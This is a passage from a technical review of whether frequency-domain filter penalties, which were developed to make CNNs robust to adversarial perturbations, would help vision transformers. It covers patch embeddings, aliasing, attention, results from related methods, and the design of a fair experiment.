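where $\mu_i$ is the average frequency after block $i$. Two further terms preserve the orientation of the patterns and the original model's predictions. About 1,300 training steps, a small fraction of one pass through ImageNet, were enough to improve adversarial robustness in all three models while keeping competitive accuracy. Since these frequencies reach only 7 cycles across the image, the gain does not come from simply blocking fine detail in the pixels. The method changes only the MLPs and the final classification layer and leaves the patch embedding as it was.

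## Why filter penalties carry over poorly to transformers

In research on attacks, "transfer" usually means building a perturbation on one model and using it against another. Shao and colleagues tested this with FGSM at budgets of up to 0.1 (about 25/255). Perturbations built on CNNs seldom fooled ViTs, while those built on ViTs fooled other models more often. These results don't show whether defences transfer, because a ViT that withstands perturbations built on a CNN might still gain nothing from a defence designed for CNNs.

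No published experiment seems to have applied a filter penalty to a transformer, including hybrids with convolutional layers. Lukasik and colleagues wrote theirs for convolution filters at least three weights wide and tested it on CNNs. They mention object detection and segmentation as possible extensions, but not other architectures. The claim that such a penalty would work poorly on transformers therefore rests on how transformers work and on experiments with other methods. There are four main arguments for the claim, and each has a reasonable reply.

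### Few of the weights are filters

The patch embedding of a ViT-B/16 has 16 × 16 × 3 × 768 = 589,824 weights, about 0.7% of the model's 86.6 million. Since it is in effect a convolution, the cosine penalty could apply to it unchanged. The other weight matrices act on the 768 channels of a token, and the order of these channels is arbitrary. Shuffling them, and the weights to match, would not change the model's output. Rapid variation in the weights from one channel to the next therefore has nothing to do with fine detail in the image.

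But a small share of the weights can have a large effect. In the ResNet-20 of Lukasik and colleagues, penalising three layers that hold about 5,000 of the network's 270,000 weights (2%) gave three quarters of the gain under AutoAttack. The patch embedding is also a better place to remove fine detail than the early layers of a ResNet, because no skip connection goes around it and later layers cannot recover what it removes.

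A 16×16 filter can also be much more selective than a 3×3 one. The penalty's high band starts at index 8 for a 16×16 filter. If training drives every coefficient in that band to zero, only about 4% of the energy in one-pixel stripes gets through to the tokens, compared with 11% for a 3×3 filter without high coefficients.

The penalty's cutoff is a bigger problem than the number of weights. Of the 256 cosine coefficients in a 16×16 filter, 192 are in the high band, the ordering term covers the lowest four, and the remaining 60 have no penalty. These 60 represent patterns with wavelengths from about 4.6 to 16 pixels, or 14 to 49 cycles across a 224-pixel image. Much of the damage that Yin and colleagues recorded on ImageNet lies in this range, since their chart of harmful waves stops at 31 cycles. ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose 7×7 filters have a similar gap, gained only 0.3 points from the penalty under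 PGD. The gap is a fault in the formula that a lower cutoff would fix, though perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

### Fine detail ends up in the channels

A row of 224 pixels contains 14 patches, each of which becomes a token, so a wave with $u$ cycles across the image advances by $u/14$ of a cycle from one token to the next. A wave with 3 cycles advances by 3/14 of a cycle, and a wave with 17 cycles advances by a whole cycle plus 3/14. Because a whole cycle leaves the phase unchanged, both waves have the same phase shift between tokens.

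| Cycles across the image | Cycles within one patch | Cycles in the pattern between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 3 |
| 17 | 1.21 | 3 |
| 45 | 3.21 | 3 |
| 112 (one-pixel stripes) | 8 | 0 |

Each colour channel of the image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 frequencies, while a 14×14 grid of tokens has 196. Each frequency across the token grid therefore corresponds to 256 frequencies in the image.

When a CNN keeps every second pixel of a single channel, this kind of confusion is permanent. It need not be permanent in a ViT-B/16, because the embedding maps the 768 pixel values of a patch to 768 channel values and can preserve all the information. Within each patch, the 3-cycle wave is a gentle slope, whereas the 17-cycle wave rises and falls, so the two produce different combinations of channel values. Later layers can use these combinations to distinguish the waves, but the waves do not differ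 in how they vary from token to token. A penalty on variation between tokens, such as the one Wróbel and colleagues used, therefore cannot single out the finer wave.

Low-pass filtering before downsampling, the usual remedy for aliasing, does not work here either. Before a stride of 16, the filter would have to remove everything above 7 cycles across the image, leaving about as much detail as a 14×14 thumbnail. The patch embedding depends on folding that fine detail into the channels. Yun and colleagues list anti-aliased attention among the many modifications of the ViT, but Grabinski and colleagues measured the robustness gains from alias-free pooling in CNNs.

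As in a CNN, later layers can recover fine detail by subtracting one filter's output from another's, even if the penalty has left only a hundredth of it. Suppose that two embedding filters share a smooth part $s$ and differ slightly in a fine part $f$:

$$50\,\big[(s + 0.01f) - (s - 0.01f)\big] = f.$$

Lukasik and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method weakens fine detail without deleting it, since the network may need some of it. However, an attacker can also benefit from the detail that remains.

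But the penalty helped CNNs despite this. If the embedding's high-frequency coefficients were exactly zero, no weighted sum of its filters could restore the detail. The model might still be accurate, because the ImageNet CNNs of Maiya and colleagues lost little or no accuracy when almost all of the highest quarter of frequencies was missing. So this argument depends on how close to zero training would push the coefficients, and nobody seems to have measured that for a patch embedding.

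### Attention has no fixed frequency response

A filter penalty restrains the same operation on every image, but attention weights depend on the image. If a perturbation changes the weights by $\Delta A_{ij}$ and the values by $\Delta v_j$, the output changes by approximately

$$\Delta y_i \approx \sum_j A_{ij}\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\,v_j.$$

The first sum resembles a convolution, but the second has no counterpart in one. For example, if two tokens have the values 1 and −1 and equal scores, the weights are ½ and ½, and the output is 0. If a perturbation raises the first token's score by 1 without changing either value, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the output rises to 0.46. No frequency response can describe this effect, because the perturbation has changed the filter itself.

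One can compute a frequency response for any one set of attention weights, as Yun and colleagues did in their simulation. But a weight penalty cannot set that response directly, because the matrices that produce the attention scores act on channels, and the resulting pattern over the image depends on the image's content.

It is still possible to penalise the weights of an attention layer, though not by frequency. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, add

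$$\lambda\left[\sigma_{\max}^2(W^Q) + \sigma_{\max}^2(W^K) + \sigma_{\max}^2(W^V)\right]$$

to the loss for every attention head in every layer. The matrices $W^Q$ and $W^K$ produce the scores, $W^V$ produces the values, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is a matrix's largest singular value. This is the closest thing to a filter penalty that researchers seem to have tried on transformers, and it resembles the spectral norm constraint for CNNs.

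Standard attention has no overall limit on how much it can amplify a change in its input, because the scores multiply one token by another and so grow faster than the input. Hu and colleagues therefore prove a limit that holds only near a given input. It contains the factor $N(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. For 196 tokens this factor alone is 38,612, so the limit is far too loose to guarantee a correct answer in practice.

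The models were pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on smaller datasets without adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, before and after adding the penalty. The PGD attack takes only two steps, at 2/255. Imagenette is a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, and ConViT is a ViT whose attention can imitate convolution.

| Model | Dataset | Two-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
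| ViT-B | CIFAR-10 | 31.9 → 52.9 | 9.1 → 10.4 |
| ViT-B | CIFAR-100 | 14.1 → 27.5 | 5.9 → 6.6 |
| ViT-B | Imagenette | 52.6 → 58.4 | 11.6 → 20.0 |
| DeiT-S | CIFAR-10 | 30.5 → 52.8 | 16.0 → 17.2 |
| ConViT-S | CIFAR-10 | 38.6 → 57.7 | 22.6 → 21.0 |
| ConViT-S | Imagenette | 49.1 → 76.2 | 10.4 → 21.4 |

On CIFAR-10, gains of around 20 points under the weak attack shrink to about one point under AutoAttack or become a small loss. The two Imagenette results account for most of the average improvement that Hu and colleagues report under AutoAttack. With adversarial training, the penalty raised ViT-B's AutoAttack accuracy from 48.3% to 48.8% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 26.1% to 22.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 64.4% to 62.0% on Imagenette.

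I would not read much into the results for the adversarially trained small models. An ordinary ViT-S scored 35.5% on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD but 46.3% under AutoAttack, which should be the stronger attack and so give the lower score.

 The attacks in that table evidently differ in some way that Hu and colleagues do not explain.

Restraining attention is therefore practical, with ordinary training taking only 1.5 times as long, but it has not made transformers much more robust. This result gives little evidence about how a penalty aimed at particular frequencies would perform, because the cap treats every direction alike.

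### The penalty targets the less exposed band

Chen and colleagues found that successful attacks harm transformers mainly through low and middle frequencies. A penalty on the highest frequencies would then target perturbations that attacks on transformers rely on less than attacks on CNNs do.

A filter penalty might also reduce transformers' use of fine detail, which may already be too low. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* argues that ViTs use too little of this detail and proposes a form of adversarial training, called HAT, to correct this. For the first 200 of 300 epochs, a ViT-B trains on ordinary ImageNet images together with copies perturbed by up to 2/255. The table shows the effect of limiting these perturbations to one part of the frequency spectrum.

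| Perturbations in training | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|
| None | 82.0% |
| Low frequencies only | 81.9% |
| High frequencies only | 83.0% |
| All frequencies | 83.2% |

The extra computation does not explain the gain, because 690 epochs of ordinary training used about the same amount and gave only 82.4%. The model trained on high-frequency perturbations also became better at classifying images from their fine detail alone. Both restricted bands were narrow, so the comparison provides little evidence about middle frequencies.

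The same experiments provide the best evidence against this argument. On a heat map, the ordinary ViT-B was highly sensitive to added high-frequency waves, and HAT reduced this sensitivity. A transformer can therefore make poor use of fine detail and still be easily disturbed by it. In the filtered attacks of Shao and colleagues, the high-frequency part of a perturbation also reduced ViT-B's accuracy more than the low-frequency part did. So a penalty has some high-frequency weakness to remove. But the heat map, like the one by Yin and colleagues, mostly covers frequencies that the cosine penalty for a 16×16 filter does not penalise.

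HAT would reduce the sensitivity by teaching the model to use fine detail more reliably, while a filter penalty would do so by discouraging the model from using fine detail at all. HAT's approach has the advantage of raising a ViT's ordinary accuracy, and it lowered ViT-B's error score on corrupted images from 46.4 to 42.2. However, these results were not measured under attack, and training that improves ordinary accuracy may do little against AutoAttack.

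*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, by Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), gives another reason to doubt that relying less on fine detail protects a ViT from changes to that detail. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 ImageNet images with either Gaussian blur, which removes fine detail, or Gaussian noise, which adds it. Despite the title, these are random corruptions, not attacks. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but made almost no difference on noisy ones. Training on noise helped with noise but not with blur.

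The blur training did not help the ViT against noise, which suggests that a ViT can learn to manage without fine detail and still be sensitive to it. The fine-tuning was brief, so longer training might have had a broader effect. Convolutional networks can also improve on blur without improving on noise. The cosine penalty made ResNet-20 much better on blurred images and worse on images with impulse noise.

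### Convolutional stems and frequency modules

Most attempts to make transformers more robust by changing their first layers add convolutions instead of smoothing the patch embedding. A convolutional stem replaces the embedding with several small convolutions, each of which shrinks the image. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) used a stem of four convolutional layers, each with a stride of 2, which together shrink the image by a factor of 16, as the patch embedding does. They trained their models against attacks at 4/255 and tested them with AutoAttack, both at that budget and at a Euclidean budget of 2 not used in training. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the patch embedding first and the stem second.

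| Model | Unaltered images | 4/255 | Euclidean budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 69.2 → 72.5 | 44.0 → 48.1 | 37.5 → 50.4 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 69.0 → 70.2 | 44.2 → 45.9 | 36.6 → 49.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4 → 72.7 | 48.6 → 49.5 | 38.0 → 48.4 |

The isotropic ConvNeXt, which has the layout of a ViT but uses convolutions instead of attention, gained almost as much from a stem as the ViT did under the Euclidean attack. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from replacing the patch embedding, whether attention or convolution follows it. The models with stems also had 100 epochs of ordinary training to fit the new layers, which could have helped them. But the stem still improved the ViT-S by 2.6 points at 4/255 when the versions with and without it both started from random weights.

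These results do not fit well with the idea that a transformer's first layer should be smoother. Small filters are worse than large ones at blocking a band of frequencies, yet the models with small filters were more robust. Singh and colleagues did not set out to test frequencies, and easier training may explain the gain, since earlier work found that stems make ordinary training more stable.

Without adversarial training, a convolutional front end reduced robustness instead. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, Shao and colleagues' ViT-B/16 with ResNet-50 features as input had 27.7% accuracy, against 39.8% for the plain model. A ResNet-50 is far larger than a four-layer stem, so the two comparisons differ in the size of the front end as well as in training. One plausible explanation is that convolutions make fine detail easier to use, so ordinary training leads the model to rely on both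 useful and fragile detail, while adversarial training leads it to ignore most of the fragile detail.

*RBFormer* (2023) treats high-frequency structure as a source of robustness. It adds convolutions to a transformer's embedding, to the layers that combine its blocks and to its MLPs. The paper argues that when a model has access to more fine detail, adversarial training finds more intricate examples, and the model learns from them. This reverses the reasoning behind the filter penalty, although it concerns models that do train on attacked images.

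Work on frequency modules has mostly carried ideas from transformers to CNNs. The smoothing behaviour of ViTs inspired Bu and colleagues' module, but they put it into ResNets. It raised a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.4% to 49.3%. In a much larger network, it reached 57.62%, against 57.61% for the best competing method. Yun and colleagues replaced attention with convolutions of several sizes and a mask that rescales frequencies, but they aimed to improve accuracy in classification, detection and segmentation rather than adversarial robustness.

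The most robust transformer trained without adversarial images is still the Swin transformer with a penalty on the size of its input gradient, and that penalty weights all frequencies equally.

### A fair test

A direct experiment would not be hard to run. It should compare a ViT-S/16 with its usual patch embedding, the same model with a convolutional stem, and a CNN of similar size. All three need the same training recipe, because changing the recipe alone moved ViT-B/16 by 20 points in tests by Shao and colleagues.

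The stem makes the comparison informative because it gives the transformer small filters like those the penalty was made for. If the penalty helps the CNN and the ViT with a stem but not the plain ViT, the patch embedding is the obstacle. If it helps only the CNN, the problem is in the attention layers or in the frequencies that transformers use. For the patch embedding, the experiment should try several cutoffs, including some low enough for the penalty to cover the range from 14 to 49 cycles.

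It also needs controls. A reversed penalty, which discourages low frequencies, would show whether the choice of band matters, as it did for ResNet-20. A ViT trained and tested on slightly blurred images would show whether the penalty achieves anything that a fixed filter does not. A third control could adapt the loss from *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, which compares a layer's outputs for an image $x$ and a smoothed copy $x^{\text{low}}$. Apart from a constant that cancels, a patch embedding $E$ is linear, so

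$$E(x) - E(x^{\text{low}}) = E(x - x^{\text{low}}).$$

The loss would therefore penalise the embedding's response to the fine detail that photographs contain. It would also define that detail over the whole image, avoiding the artificial boundaries between patches.

The perturbation budget matters as much as the choice of models, because at 4/255 every version without adversarial training would probably score zero. At 0.001, ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a penalty could raise or lower the score. The test could start there and increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero. A separate comparison with adversarial training could follow Singh and colleagues in using 4/255, and compare the penalty's effect with the four-point gain from a stem.

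Detecting small gains also requires many images. At around 50% accuracy, the sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points with the 1,000 images that Shao and colleagues attacked and 0.7 points with the 5,000 that Singh and colleagues used. It would also require repeated training runs, since the ImageNet results for the original penalty came from one run each.

Finally, some attacks should be limited to one of three frequency bands: below 7 cycles across the image, where a perturbation mainly changes the pattern between tokens; from 7 to 56 cycles, most of which the current penalty does not cover; and above 56 cycles. If the penalty fails for the reasons given here, it should make the ViT more resistant to attacks in the highest band and leave it about as vulnerable as before to attacks in the other two.
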